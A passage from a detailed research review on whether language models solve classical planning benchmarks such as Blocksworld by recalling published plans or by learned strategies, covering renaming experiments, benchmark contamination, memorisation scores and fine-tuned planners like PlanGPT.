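Recognition may have helped Gemini despite the equal losses. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 lost far more in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport than in the other four domains, so renaming may do more damage there, and Gemini may have avoided some of it by recognising the domains. These counts can't show how Gemini would have done without recognising them. The other two models' concentrated losses would also make sense if familiar names normally remind a model of a strategy. But the four domains are harder for these models even with ordinary names, and hard tasks leave less room for extra mistakes.

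The results also varied a good deal within the totals. After renaming, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven fewer tasks in Floortile and four more in Transport. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 35 Blocksworld tasks with ordinary names and 39 with random strings. Renaming adds no information, so these gains are probably due to chance, and a change of three or four tasks in one domain means little. A net loss of one task can also be the result of several losses and gains.

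Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned for much longer on renamed tasks and sometimes reached its token limit, which may explain some of its failures. Part of the increase may come from the names themselves, because a random string usually takes more tokens to write than a short name like "b12". Still, a model that identified the task and then reproduced a memorised plan would not need to reason longer.

A model that recognises renamed Blocksworld can still put every block on the table and build from there. Gemini often does this, even when part of a goal tower is already in place. The small drop in the number of Blocksworld tasks it solved after the renaming, from 34 to 31, is therefore not evidence against a learned strategy.

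### The choice of names

Random strings may be one of the easier disguises. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on Blocksworld with many sets of names. Its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%. It did worst when the new names suggested another coherent activity, such as gardening or a court case, and better when the names were unrelated. With random strings, it recognised Blocksworld outright and used only about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for the other names. The researchers suspect that a version of Mystery Blocksworld was in the training data. QwQ-32B could also have recognised the structure, as Gemini did, because random strings don't suggest any other activity.

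Drops in performance after renaming are hard to compare across studies that use different kinds of new names. A drop with misleading names may be large because the model still relies on their usual meanings, and a drop with random strings may be small only because the model still recognises the original task.

Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, searched for the names that would harm planning most. They trained a small language model to invent vocabularies, rewarding it whenever the target model failed to produce a valid plan, with a further reward for names far in meaning from the originals. A second model read the target model's reasoning and suggested how to confuse it further. The rest of the task description stayed the same, so a classical planner could still solve every task. The attacks reduced planning success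 by more than 70%, even for methods designed to be robust. The target models' reasoning also got worse, although they still showed some understanding of the domain. Because these are worst cases, they show how far bad names can mislead a model but not what it relies on when the names are good.

Renaming tasks gradually gives a better idea of how renaming hurts performance. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) generated 40 small Blocksworld tasks and replaced more and more of the action and predicate names with meaningless ones, without changing any task's optimal plan length. They tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model.

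| Names replaced | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid plans | 67.5% | 62.5% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 40.0% |

The model never refused a task, but it wrote more actions that were malformed or not allowed at that point in the plan. With only 40 tasks, the difference between neighbouring columns could be chance, but the overall decline is substantial. The steady rise in illegal actions looks more like a solver that follows the rules less reliably as the words lose their meaning than like recall of a stored plan. If the familiar names mainly triggered such recall, one would expect success to collapse at some point.

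### Added constraints

Researchers can also change the task so that the standard solution no longer works. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoPE, a benchmark that adds a one-sentence constraint to each task. Some constraints change the starting arrangement or the goal. Others forbid an action, require one move to follow another, or limit the height of the towers during the plan. A few make the task impossible.

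The Blocksworld tasks have 2 to 15 blocks. The renamed version uses neutral placeholders such as "action1" and "object1". The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model wrote the plan directly.

| Model | Ordinary | Ordinary, with constraint | Renamed | Renamed, with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 | 59 | 88 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking mode | 92 | 48 | 33 | 12 |
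| DeepSeek-R1 | 91 | 54 | 24 | 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61 | 28 | 10 | 4 |

Huang and colleagues interpret the large drops in performance on renamed tasks as a sign of some memorisation. Gemini 3 Flash's performance fell only slightly with renaming alone, but combining renaming with a constraint lowered it far more than expected from the two separate drops. One possible reason is that the model recognised the renamed Blocksworld tasks and applied its usual strategy, which didn't work under the constraint.

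Another part of the experiment makes that explanation less convincing. Huang and colleagues also asked the models to translate each task into PDDL and left the planning to a classical planner. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 translated every renamed task correctly when there were no constraints. With constraints, Gemini's score fell to 31, or to 55 when it first wrote the files without the constraint and then amended them. Since the models weren't doing the planning, these failures come from misreading or mistranslating the constraint. Many of the failures in direct planning probably have the same cause.

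The translation results also help to interpret DeepSeek-V3.2's fall from 92 to 33 on renamed tasks without constraints. The model could state the renamed rules correctly in PDDL but usually couldn't plan with them. This suggests that it struggled to use the rules over many steps, or that the new names didn't remind it of a strategy. The correct translations don't prove deep understanding, because turning a description full of placeholders into PDDL may be little more than copying.

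### What a drop in success can show

Göbel and colleagues support their recall explanation by citing earlier models' sharp drop in performance on renamed Blocksworld. But Valmeekam and colleagues had also generated the tasks with ordinary names, so GPT-4 could have recalled published plans for only a few of them, unless the tasks were so small that many matched published ones by accident. A drop in performance between fresh tasks and their renamed versions therefore can't be strong evidence that a model recalls specific plans. It shows that the model benefits from the meaning of the words, perhaps because they cue a learned strategy or make the rules easier to follow.

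A drop in accuracy on renamed tasks doesn't show that a model isn't reasoning, either. An ideal reasoner would do equally well after a change of names, but an imperfect one will make more mistakes when every rule is harder to remember. Valmeekam and colleagues gave their human participants only the ordinary names. Without results for people on Mystery Blocksworld, it is hard to say how large a drop would be suspicious.

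If a model's performance drops little or not at all when tasks are renamed, it doesn't depend on the familiar vocabulary. This is true of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and given how quickly the GPT models improved, newer models may well lose even less. But the model could still be either searching or following a learned strategy, because such a strategy depends on the task's structure, which renaming preserves. A learned strategy is less likely where the model shows no sign of recognising the domain, as in Gemini's results for Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers and Spanner, though a model can use a familiar routine without naming the domain in its reasoning.

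A more useful test for instance recall compares published tasks with fresh tasks of the same size and kind, both with their ordinary names. A model that has memorised published plans should do better on the published tasks or return shorter plans for them. Göbel and colleagues could run this test by generating a second set of 102 tasks with the same numbers of blocks.

Renaming could also help explain short plans if researchers compared plan lengths as well as successes. A model that applies the same rule to a task and its renamed version should return plans of about the same length for both. If its plans became longer under the new names, the old names must have helped it find shorter ones, for example by prompting a more efficient strategy or a remembered plan. Using fresh tasks would largely rule out remembered plans. This comparison may not require new runs, because Corrêa and colleagues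 intend to publish their logs, which should contain the plans for both versions of each task.

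## Contamination in planning benchmarks and how to measure recall

If a model does better on published tasks than on matching fresh ones, the likely reason is contamination, which means that its training data included the published tasks, their solutions or close equivalents. How it helped depends on what the training data contained, because a model learns different things from a finished plan, a task file and a textbook chapter.

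### What can leak

Instance recall is possible only if a model's training data included solution plans. A task file contains no plan, so training on the file alone helps little.

Task generators, which are programs that write new tasks for a domain, usually at random, are another source of contamination. Anyone can use one to make thousands of tasks, solve them with a classical planner and train a model on the results. The model may then have trained on many tasks of the same kind as the test tasks without having seen any of the test tasks themselves. Having seen only the domain file in training would give a model little advantage in a study like that of Göbel and colleagues, whose prompts included the file.

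Written explanations teach a strategy directly. One paragraph on taking the towers apart and rebuilding them describes a strategy that works for all 102 competition tasks, but a filter that searches for copies of those tasks would leave that paragraph in the training data.

### What is public about the 2000 tasks

Solution plans for the tasks in the AIPS 2000 planning competition are online. The competition's official page, hosted by the conference organisation ICAPS, offers an archive of about 60 MB when unpacked, with all the domains and tasks and every plan that the competing planners found within 30 minutes of computing time per task. The page is undated. *AIPS 2000 Planning Competition* (Bacchus, 2001) gives an overview of the results.

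Later projects made the material easier to get. *Planning.Domains* (Muise, 2016) presents the website planning.domains as a central collection of planning resources. Programs can request any task in the site's database. Its client software, AI-Planning's *API Tools*, has one command that prints a stored plan for a given task and another that submits a new plan. Some of the competition's Blocksworld tasks are also in public code repositories as plain text.

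A model could recall the plan for a specific benchmark task from its training data, but the way the plans are stored makes this less likely. The official plans are in a compressed archive, and planning.domains returns a plan only on request. Software that collects web pages for training data would not normally unpack the archive or request plans from the site. Plain-text copies are easier to collect, but copies of the tasks alone contain no plans for a model to memorise.

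The archived plans also come from many planners, so their quality probably varies. One competitor was PbR, Ambite and Knoblock's planner, which rewrites plans to shorten them, and some of its plans may be close to optimal. Even if a model had memorised the whole archive, that alone would not explain why it returned the shortest plan for each task.

Comparing Claude Haiku 4.5's plans with the archived ones action by action would be a direct test of instance recall. Plans of the same length can order their actions very differently. For example, two towers of five blocks can come down in 70 orders, even if every block goes to the table. Long exact matches would be strong evidence of recall, unless both solvers had followed the order of the blocks in the task file.

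Generators have also been public for a long time. Hoffmann's *FF domain collection* offers generators for 20 domains, including those from the first two competitions. *PDDL Generators*, a larger collection by Seipp, Torralba and Hoffmann, includes one for the four-action Blocksworld of the 2000 competition. That generator uses a program by Slaney and Thiébaux to draw two random arrangements of up to 200 blocks, one for the start and one for the goal.

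Tasks from this generator may not match the competition's closely enough for a fair comparison. The goal of BLOCKS-9-2 is a single tower, but only about 8% of possible arrangements of nine blocks are single towers. A matched set of new tasks would need the same numbers of towers and blocks.

### Near-duplicates

Model developers try to remove test items from training data, mostly by searching for shared text. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 searched for runs of 13 matching words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied what such filters miss. They call a training item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, however different the wording. One of their examples is a Python exercise on flattening a nested list. The test solution and the training item share an idea but almost no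 text, because the first keeps its own stack of unfinished lists and the second uses a function that calls itself.

Researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, which the model's developers publish. A separate model turned each text into a vector, placing texts with similar content close together. The search covered all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the earlier data, about 260 GB in total. For each test item, a language model judged the 100 closest texts in each of five datasets.

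Every item in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several published filters, and none removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Together, the filters removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

The prevalence figures are reported as lower bounds because the judge missed more duplicates than it wrongly flagged. But an item counts as contaminated if the judge wrongly flags even one of up to 500 candidates. Such errors hardly matter for MBPP, where about 40% of the sampled close matches were duplicates, but they make the CodeForces figure less certain.

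To measure the effect, they trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half of each benchmark and tested it on both halves. MuSR contains reasoning questions about long stories, and ZebraLogic contains logic-grid puzzles. When they tried several kinds of semantic duplicate, the table shows the kind with the highest score on the seen half. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: seen / unseen half | Semantic duplicates: seen / unseen half |
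|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 87.5 / 87.9 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 |

On MuSR, the half without duplicates gained as much as the half with them. Training on texts that were only similar to the test items made almost no difference there, so a shared topic can't explain the gain.

A second experiment used a more realistic proportion of duplicates. From the MBPP search, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about four in every 10,000 training examples are duplicates of any given test item. They mixed MuSR duplicates into ordinary training data at that rate, and three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen items than the same models trained without the duplicates. However, 125 items each had duplicates at that rate, so duplicates made up 5% of the mixture. Part of the difference for Olmo 3 also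 arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse towards the end of training.

Spiesberger and colleagues call the gains shallow because they mostly didn't extend to related benchmarks, but the evidence is thin. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the benchmark they compared with MuSR, so an improvement there would have been hard to detect. On the benchmark they compared with MBPP, the score rose from 55.3% to 67.0%.

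Filters based on shared text should do at least as badly on planning tasks. There are 362,880 ways to reassign the names of nine blocks, and each gives the same task and plan apart from the names. Reordering the starting facts changes the text further without changing the task. But the domain file is identical for every task, so a filter that matched on it would remove every text that quotes the domain.

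The definition of a duplicate also becomes very broad in planning. If a model can learn to take towers apart and rebuild them from one worked Blocksworld task, that task is a semantic duplicate of all the others. Soft contamination is then one way of learning a strategy. Fresh tasks, such as the 360 by Corrêa and colleagues, protect against recall of specific instances but not against the use of a strategy learned from similar tasks.

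It is unclear how much semantic duplicates would help with planning tasks. They did not help with the logic-grid puzzles, which are probably the closest of the three benchmarks to planning. But that result is hard to interpret, because Olmo 3's original training data contained about half of the ZebraLogic test set word for word. Searching Olmo 3's training data for Blocksworld plans in the same way would show how common they are there, but not how common they are in Haiku 4.5's training data, which are not public.

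### New domains

An unpublished domain can't have leaked into training data. Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues wrote 24 new domains by hand for *ALPSBench* because the planning competition's domains had become too familiar. They report that chatbots now often reproduce the entire Blocksworld domain file unprompted.

Each new domain had to pass a syntax check, include solvable tasks, use clear names and have its own rules, so renamed versions of old domains did not qualify. Eight domains, such as running a laundromat, are easy and involve simple chains of actions. Eight medium domains add features like limited resources and movement on a grid. In the eight hard domains, an action's effects can depend on circumstances or apply to every object of a given type.

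ALPSBench tests whether a model can write a domain's actions in PDDL from an English description, not whether it can find plans. It uses classical planners only to check the result, so it doesn't compare models with planners. The nine models tested include o4-mini, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

The table gives the average share of domain files that were valid PDDL, for three ways of writing the actions. The models could correct syntax errors up to three times.

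| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 95.8% | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| One at a time, revising earlier actions | 94.4% | 88.9% | 70.8% |
| All actions at once | 88.9% | 90.3% | 66.6% |

Far fewer files had the right meaning. For the easy and medium domains, a planner produced up to 100 plans per task from the model's version and from the original, and a validator checked whether each version's plans worked in the other. GPT-5-mini did best, with five of 16 domains matching the original. The hard domains were tested with one plan from each version, and for the best model, each plan worked in the other version on 11 of 32 tasks. The most common fault in the hard domains was leaving out conditions, which allowed actions when they should have been impossible.

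These low scores can't be put down to unfamiliarity, because the main results include no familiar domains for comparison. The new domains also use familiar words. Models did about as well with only an action's name and parameters as they did with a one-line summary added. Tantakoun and colleagues attribute this to names such as "light-fire", which already suggest what the action does.

The same domains could be used to test planning. A model would receive the original domain file and a task, and a planner would supply the reference plan length. The test would work only while the domain files stay secret. Tantakoun and colleagues intend to publish only the English descriptions, score submissions on their own server, add new domains regularly and embed hidden markers that would reveal later leaks.

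### Advice from planning researchers

In *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2025) urged people who study language models to adopt the planning field's evaluation methods. Their version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position* (2026), lists common pitfalls and how to avoid them.

To avoid contamination, they recommend new domains where possible and freshly generated tasks otherwise. They warn that a generator can produce the same task twice under different names, so a random split can put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. Separating tasks by size helps only if the larger tasks need longer plans. For example, if a benchmark limits plans to ten actions, a Blocksworld solver can move at most five blocks, however many are on the table.

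They also discuss systems that let a model guess until a validator accepts a plan, as the direct method does. When such a system succeeds, they suggest asking whether valid plans are common among the model's guesses or whether the benchmark overlaps with the model's training data. A learned strategy is an example of the first explanation, since it makes valid plans common among the guesses even when they are rare among all possible action sequences. Reporting the number of attempts helps readers judge how common valid plans are among the guesses.

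They also advise researchers to check every plan with a separate validation program and to compare a model with planners that offer similar guarantees, naming the exact configuration. Göbel and colleagues do most of this, but their tasks are all public and come from a single domain.

Blocksworld is a risky choice as the only test domain. Katz and colleagues use it as their example of a domain where a fixed rule, in effect unstacking the blocks and then stacking them into the goal arrangement, solves every task without search. They caution against drawing conclusions about planning in general from such domains.

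They consider it meaningless to count how often a planner returns optimal plans if it can't guarantee them. That rule is sensible for choosing a planner, but it doesn't suit the question of recall, because how often a model's plans are optimal, and on which tasks, is evidence about where those plans come from.

### A score for memorisation

In 2024, Xie, Huang and colleagues, in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, proposed a way to measure memorisation by changing each problem slightly. They used "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which from their statements. A program replaced one statement, or part of one, and computed the new answer. Their score is

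LiMem = Acc × (1 − CR),

where Acc is the share of problems the model solves and CR is the share of those that it still solves after the change. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 60 of those 90 after the change. Its score is 0.9 × (1 − 60/90) = 0.3, which is simply the 30 puzzles it lost, divided by 100.

Xie and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. The scores reached about 0.5 on the eight-person training puzzles. The models also got better at puzzles they had not seen. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only the answers, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none. As training went on, the models failed the changed versions of a smaller share of the puzzles they had solved, but the score still rose because they solved many more of the original puzzles.

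A model that plans unreliably can score as though it had memorised some problems, even if it has memorised none. If it solves each problem with probability p, independently of the others, it solves both versions with probability p². Its expected score is therefore p − p² = p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5.

In the results by Göbel and colleagues, the agentic method failed on 15 tasks that the direct method had solved, although the tasks were the same. If the switch of method counts as the "small change", the score is 15/102, or about 0.15. A score of that size on altered tasks would therefore be weak evidence of recall.

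Research on soft contamination points to a second gap. If training on near-duplicates of some benchmark items also improves performance on items without them, a model can solve a slightly changed item because the benchmark was in its training data. A low recall score is therefore evidence against recall of specific items, but it does not rule out a strategy learned from the benchmark.

### Applying the idea to plan length

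Short plans call for a version of the score that measures length as well as success. One can change a single goal, recompute the optimal length and see whether the model's plans move further from the optimum. If L is the length of the model's plan and L* the optimal length, the excess is

e = L/L* − 1.

For example, in the five-block task used earlier to compare simple rules, A starts on B, D starts on E, and C stands alone. The goal is B on C, A on B and D on A, and the shortest plan has 8 actions. If "B on C" is replaced with "B on E", the shortest plan has 10 actions. D has to leave E before B can go there, but it can't reach its final position until A is on B, so it first has to be put on the table or on C.

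| Solver | Original task | Changed task | Change in excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal solver | 8 actions (0%) | 10 actions (0%) | 0 points |
| Unstack-Stack | 10 actions (25%) | 10 actions (0%) | −25 points |
| Recites the old optimal plan, then repairs it | 8 actions (0%) | 18 actions (80%) | +80 points |

The reciting solver first builds its tower on C. To move the tower to E, it has to take off D and A, move B, and put A and D back, which adds ten actions.

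Unstack-Stack's excess changes too, although it remembers nothing, so one task proves little. Averaging over many tasks helps, but the altered tasks might still be harder or easier as a group. A control set of fresh tasks, altered in the same way, would correct for that. With e′ as the mean excess after the change, the measure of recall becomes

R = (e′ − e on published tasks) − (e′ − e on fresh tasks).

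If the excess rose from 12% to 30% on the published tasks and from 15% to 20% on the fresh ones, R would be 18 − 5 = 13 percentage points. Slaney and Thiébaux's optimal solver can compute L* for tasks of every size in the competition.

If the altered goal changes only the top block of a tower, a recited plan may need just a new ending, and the model can still return a short plan. A change near the bottom affects most of the steps that follow. When the goal is a single tower, as in BLOCKS-9-2, the only way to replace one "on" fact with another is to cut the tower in two and put the lower part on top of the upper part. A tower of nine blocks can be cut in eight places, and each cut gives the tower a new bottom block.

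Excess length can be calculated only for valid plans, so it leaves out cases where a model recites the old plan without repairing it and fails the altered task. Researchers should therefore report R alongside the number of tasks the model solved before the change but failed after it. Retries can hide these failures, because the validator rejects the recited plan and the model tries again. Researchers should keep the rejected attempts, since an old plan given for a new goal would be the clearest sign of instance recall.

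## Planning models whose training data are known

Anthropic has not published Claude Haiku 4.5's training data, so outsiders can only infer whether the model memorised plans for the competition tasks. Researchers who train a planning model themselves can compare its test tasks with its training tasks.

*Learning General Policies for Planning through GPT Models* (Rossetti, Tummolo and colleagues, 2024) describes PlanGPT, which was trained from scratch to write plans, with a separate model for each domain. *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* (Fritzsche, Gestrin and Seipp, 2025) later reported overlap between PlanGPT's training and test data for Visitall, a domain in which a robot has to visit every cell of a grid. Of the 6,231 test files, 1,931 were identical to training files. All but one of the 2,419 different starting states in the test set also occurred in training,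 so a high score on this test can't distinguish recall from planning.

Other researchers fine-tune a general language model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. Only the fine-tuning data are then known, and the model's original training data may have included other plans.

### New tasks in familiar domains

In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen-3-1.7B. They generated 4,000 tasks in each of ten competition domains, solved them with a satisficing planner, and checked every plan with a validator. They used 80% of these 40,000 examples for training and the rest for validation. They tested the model on 100 other tasks per domain, removing duplicates so that no test example also appeared in training.

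They also trained three variants. One replaced the names in the tasks with placeholders such as "a_0". Another used a compact plan format without step numbers, parentheses or an end marker. The third used the compact format and added reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several plans for a task and receives a reward for each. The table gives the percentage of valid plans.

| Domain | Ordinary | Renamed | Compact | Compact, with reinforcement learning |
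|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 90 | 100 | 4 | 92 |
| Childsnack | 91 | 90 | 95 | 88 |
| Ferry | 99 | 96 | 95 | 92 |
| Floortile | 100 | 93 | 73 | 80 |
| Maintenance | 98 | 0 | 99 | 98 |
| Miconic | 95 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| Parking | 56 | 45 | 62 | 14 |
| Satellite | 16 | 13 | 16 | 34 |
| Spanner | 100 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Transport | 84 | 86 | 88 | 91 |
| Mean | 82.9 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 78.1 |

Belcamino and colleagues conclude that the model depends heavily on the surface form of the text, because its averages are lower on the renamed and compact variants. But most of each drop comes from one domain. Without Maintenance, renaming lowers the average only from 81.2% to 79.3%. Without Blocksworld, the compact format lowers it from 82.1% to 79.8%.

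The renamed variant also had an advantage over the models used in most renaming tests, because it was trained on renamed tasks. The placeholders changed from one example to the next, so the model could not memorise action names and had to take them from the prompt. In nine of the ten domains, it used these names about as well as the ordinary model used familiar ones.

The collapse in Blocksworld may be partly due to chance variation in training. Each variant had only one training run, and the ordinary model's score in that domain went from 96% after one pass through the data to 50% after two and 90% after three. Reinforcement learning raised the compact variant's score to 92% without changing the format.

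During reinforcement learning, the validator gave a reward of 1 for a valid plan, 0.1 for a plan of legal actions that missed the goal, −0.1 for a plan with an illegal action, and 0 for other failures. A compact model that had made one pass through the data averaged 51.9%, and half a pass of this training raised its average to 80.1%. Reinforcement learning needed fewer passes than ordinary fine-tuning, but each pass took about five times as long.

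The model probably didn't get its high scores in familiar domains by recalling individual tasks from its training data, although removing identical examples doesn't remove tasks that differ only in their object names. It seems to have learned a strategy for each domain, and the next experiment tested whether it had learned anything more general.

### New domains and longer plans

None of the four models produced a valid plan for any of 500 tasks from Rover and Briefcase, two domains outside the training set. The plans followed PDDL syntax and rarely broke the domain's rules, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The models had apparently learned to follow a new domain's rules but not to use them to reach a goal. This is the result one would expect if each of a model's strategies worked in only one domain.

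Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, included a test that differed less from the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on English descriptions of tasks in eight domains, with 4,000 tasks per domain and plans of 3 to 16 actions. They tested it on new tasks with plans of the same lengths, tasks with plans of 17 to 32 actions, two new domains, and two training domains with misleading names.

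The model solved 99.3% of the tasks with familiar plan lengths but only 34.8% of those with longer plans. In Blocksworld, its success rate fell from 98.5% to 13.5%. Longer plans give more chances for error, but at the same error rate per action, the model would still have completed about 93% of plans five times as long (0.985^5). Its error rate per action must have been much higher on the larger tasks, so it had learned something narrower than a procedure like Unstack-Stack, which works for any number of blocks.

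The model solved no tasks in the new domains and none of the renamed tasks. Given renamed Blocksworld, it wrote the ordinary Blocksworld actions, even when the researchers supplied the first action as a hint. This is recall of a domain's vocabulary rather than of a plan for a particular task. The renamed variant by Belcamino and colleagues coped with unfamiliar names despite having a quarter as many parameters, so the training data's fixed vocabulary is a more likely cause of the failure than the model's size.

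Huang and colleagues also tried several ways to improve the training. One shuffled the sentences in each description. Three more built on the shuffled version. In one, the model restated the goal and estimated the number of remaining actions before each step. In another, it wrote out each action's conditions and effects. In the third, it practised marking wrong actions and trying again. The table shows the results, with reinforcement learning applied to the plain model.

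| Training | Familiar lengths: valid | Longer: valid | New domains: valid | New domains: all actions legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 99.3% | 34.8% | 0% | 20.1% |
| Shuffled | 99.5% | 35.0% | 0% | 75.5% |
| Shuffled, goal and remaining steps | 96.8% | 12.1% | 5.5% | 53.4% |
| Shuffled, conditions and effects | 98.9% | 29.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Shuffled, self-correction | 99.7% | 32.6% | 0% | 70.9% |
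| Reinforcement learning | 99.2% | 41.5% | 12.5% | 23.0% |

Writing out conditions and effects made every plan in the new domains legal, but none reached the goal, much like the wandering plans for Rover and Briefcase. Step-by-step reasoning also worked less well for longer plans. The model that estimated the remaining steps tended to give numbers within its training range. When the researchers supplied the first 15 actions, so that the rest of the plan had a familiar length, a model using both kinds of reasoning improved from 23.8% to 54.2%. Unfamiliar plan length therefore caused much of its difficulty, but not all.

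In the reinforcement learning experiment, the model trained on a tenth of the longer tasks, so the remaining ones no longer tested it on completely unfamiliar lengths. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same tasks helped less, however. An invalid plan also received a partial reward for the longest stretch of actions it shared with a reference plan, which encourages imitation.

Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more likely to find a valid plan on its first attempt, without enabling it to solve many more tasks. Huang and colleagues take its 12.5% success in new domains as a sign of general planning strategies, but the plain model solved 12.2% of the same tasks with three attempts, and the reinforcement-learning model stayed at 12.5% even with five.

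Fritzsche and colleagues tried to improve performance on larger tasks by changing how models treat object names. A model has to learn that swapping the names doesn't change the task. In symmetry-aware training, a model processes two copies of each task with different object names and is penalised for differences between its internal calculations for the two. The researchers also changed the model's design so that the order of the facts in a task has no effect.

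Their Blocksworld training tasks had four, six or seven blocks, and the larger test tasks had 9 to 17. The new model solved at most 13% of the larger tasks. It did better on larger tasks in Visitall (64%) and in Gripper (79%), where a robot carries balls between two rooms, but solved none in Logistics. PlanGPT, retrained on the same data, solved at most 2% of the larger tasks in any of the four domains.

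Without symmetry-aware training, the redesigned model solved 15% of the larger tasks in Blocksworld, 85% in Gripper and 47% in Visitall. The training clearly helped only in Visitall, so most of the improvement over PlanGPT probably came from the redesign.

### How short their plans are

Abdelkader, Fiorino and Pellier (2026), in *A complementary study on PlanGPT*, compared the lengths of PlanGPT's plans with those of Fast Downward, a classical planner. They ran PlanGPT on competition tasks in seven domains, generating one plan per task. They then ran Fast Downward on the same tasks with both a greedy search that stops at its first plan and an optimal A* search.

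They used the planning competitions' quality score, which combines plan length with success, and treated the shortest plan from any of the three methods as the best known. Dividing a method's average score by the share of tasks it solved gives a measure of plan length alone. A method scores 1 on this measure if each of its plans was as short as the shortest one found for that task.

| Domain | PlanGPT: solved | Greedy: solved | PlanGPT: length measure | Greedy: length measure |
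|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100% | 100% | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Depot | 85% | 80% | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Floortile | 97% | 34% | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Satellite | 60% | 100% | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Zenotravel | 90% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Logistics | 43% | 100% | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Driverlog | 80% | 100% | 0.66 | 0.99 |

Abdelkader and colleagues conclude that PlanGPT is no better than greedy search, based on total scores of 5.02 and 5.36 out of 7. In some domains, however, the two methods' plans differed greatly in length, which the totals don't show. PlanGPT's plans were clearly shorter in Blocksworld, Depot and Floortile, about equal in Satellite, and longer in the other three domains. Wherever the success rates differ, the last two columns cover different sets of solved tasks. In Blocksworld, they cover the same tasks because both methods solved all of them.

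In Blocksworld, PlanGPT's plans were never longer than the greedy ones. On the 80% of tasks that A* finished, PlanGPT's average score works out at about 0.96, so its plans were roughly 4% longer than optimal. PlanGPT predicted each plan one word at a time, without comparing alternatives. It was trained only on a planner's solutions to generated tasks, with no textbooks or web pages.

This evidence is useful but small in scale. Judging by the percentages, some domains had only about 20 tasks. The greedy search is also a weak baseline, comparable to LAMA-first rather than anytime LAMA. Abdelkader and colleagues did not check whether PlanGPT's training set contained the competition tasks, so the smaller ones may have been there under different names. It would also help to compare PlanGPT's plans with the ones it was trained on, because if those were already short, the model needed only to imitate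 them.

Fritzsche and colleagues provide a stronger comparison. To judge their models' plans, they searched for optimal plans with a planner that had up to five hours per task. Where it found none, they ran LAMA for two hours and used its best plan. On 11 of these tasks, at least one of their models found a shorter plan than LAMA's within seconds. The average reduction in plan length was about 5%, and the largest was 18 actions.

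None of the 11 tasks can be from Blocksworld, because the models found these plans with a method that solved no larger Blocksworld tasks. A simulator rules out illegal actions, the model picks the most probable legal one, and the simulator gives it the new state. The method doesn't search through alternative plans. Instance recall is also impossible if the 11 were among the larger tasks, which had more balls or cells than any training task. They very likely were, because the training tasks were small enough for the researchers to explore every state.

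The models did not usually beat the planners. The best single model found a shorter plan than LAMA on only five tasks, and in Visitall the plans for larger grids were on average longer than the best known. Still, these results show that a learned strategy can produce a shorter plan than a long run of LAMA does.

*Deep Learning for Generalised Planning with Background Knowledge* (2024) supports the same point with models that are not language models. It reports that learned policies, which choose an action for each state, gave significantly shorter plans than the planner LAMA in every domain tested except Satellite. The simpler policies they started from, which used only background knowledge about each domain, did the same.

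### Legal moves and internal states

A model has to keep track of what its actions change to apply a strategy, but not to recite a memorised plan. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) looked for signs of this tracking in Gemma 2, an open Google model with nine billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks and on a simplified version of Logistics.

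The researchers compared three kinds of training plans: plans from a planner, which they call optimal; random walks, which take legal actions at random and treat the final state as the goal; and random walks that never return to an earlier state. After training on plans alone, the models solved about 99% of new tasks of the same size.

The training data make this success less impressive. The random walks included 1,013 different goal states, which is the number of states that three, four or five blocks can form (22 + 125 + 866), counting those with a block in the hand. The models trained on about a quarter of these walks, but that quarter probably still included nearly every goal. A new test task therefore usually combined a goal from the training data with a different starting state.

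To examine the models' internal states, Emami and colleagues used linear probes. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. The researchers gave the model a task, the beginning of its own plan and one possible next action, and recorded the activations for that action. A probe is a separate, simple classifier that calculates

p = σ(w · x),

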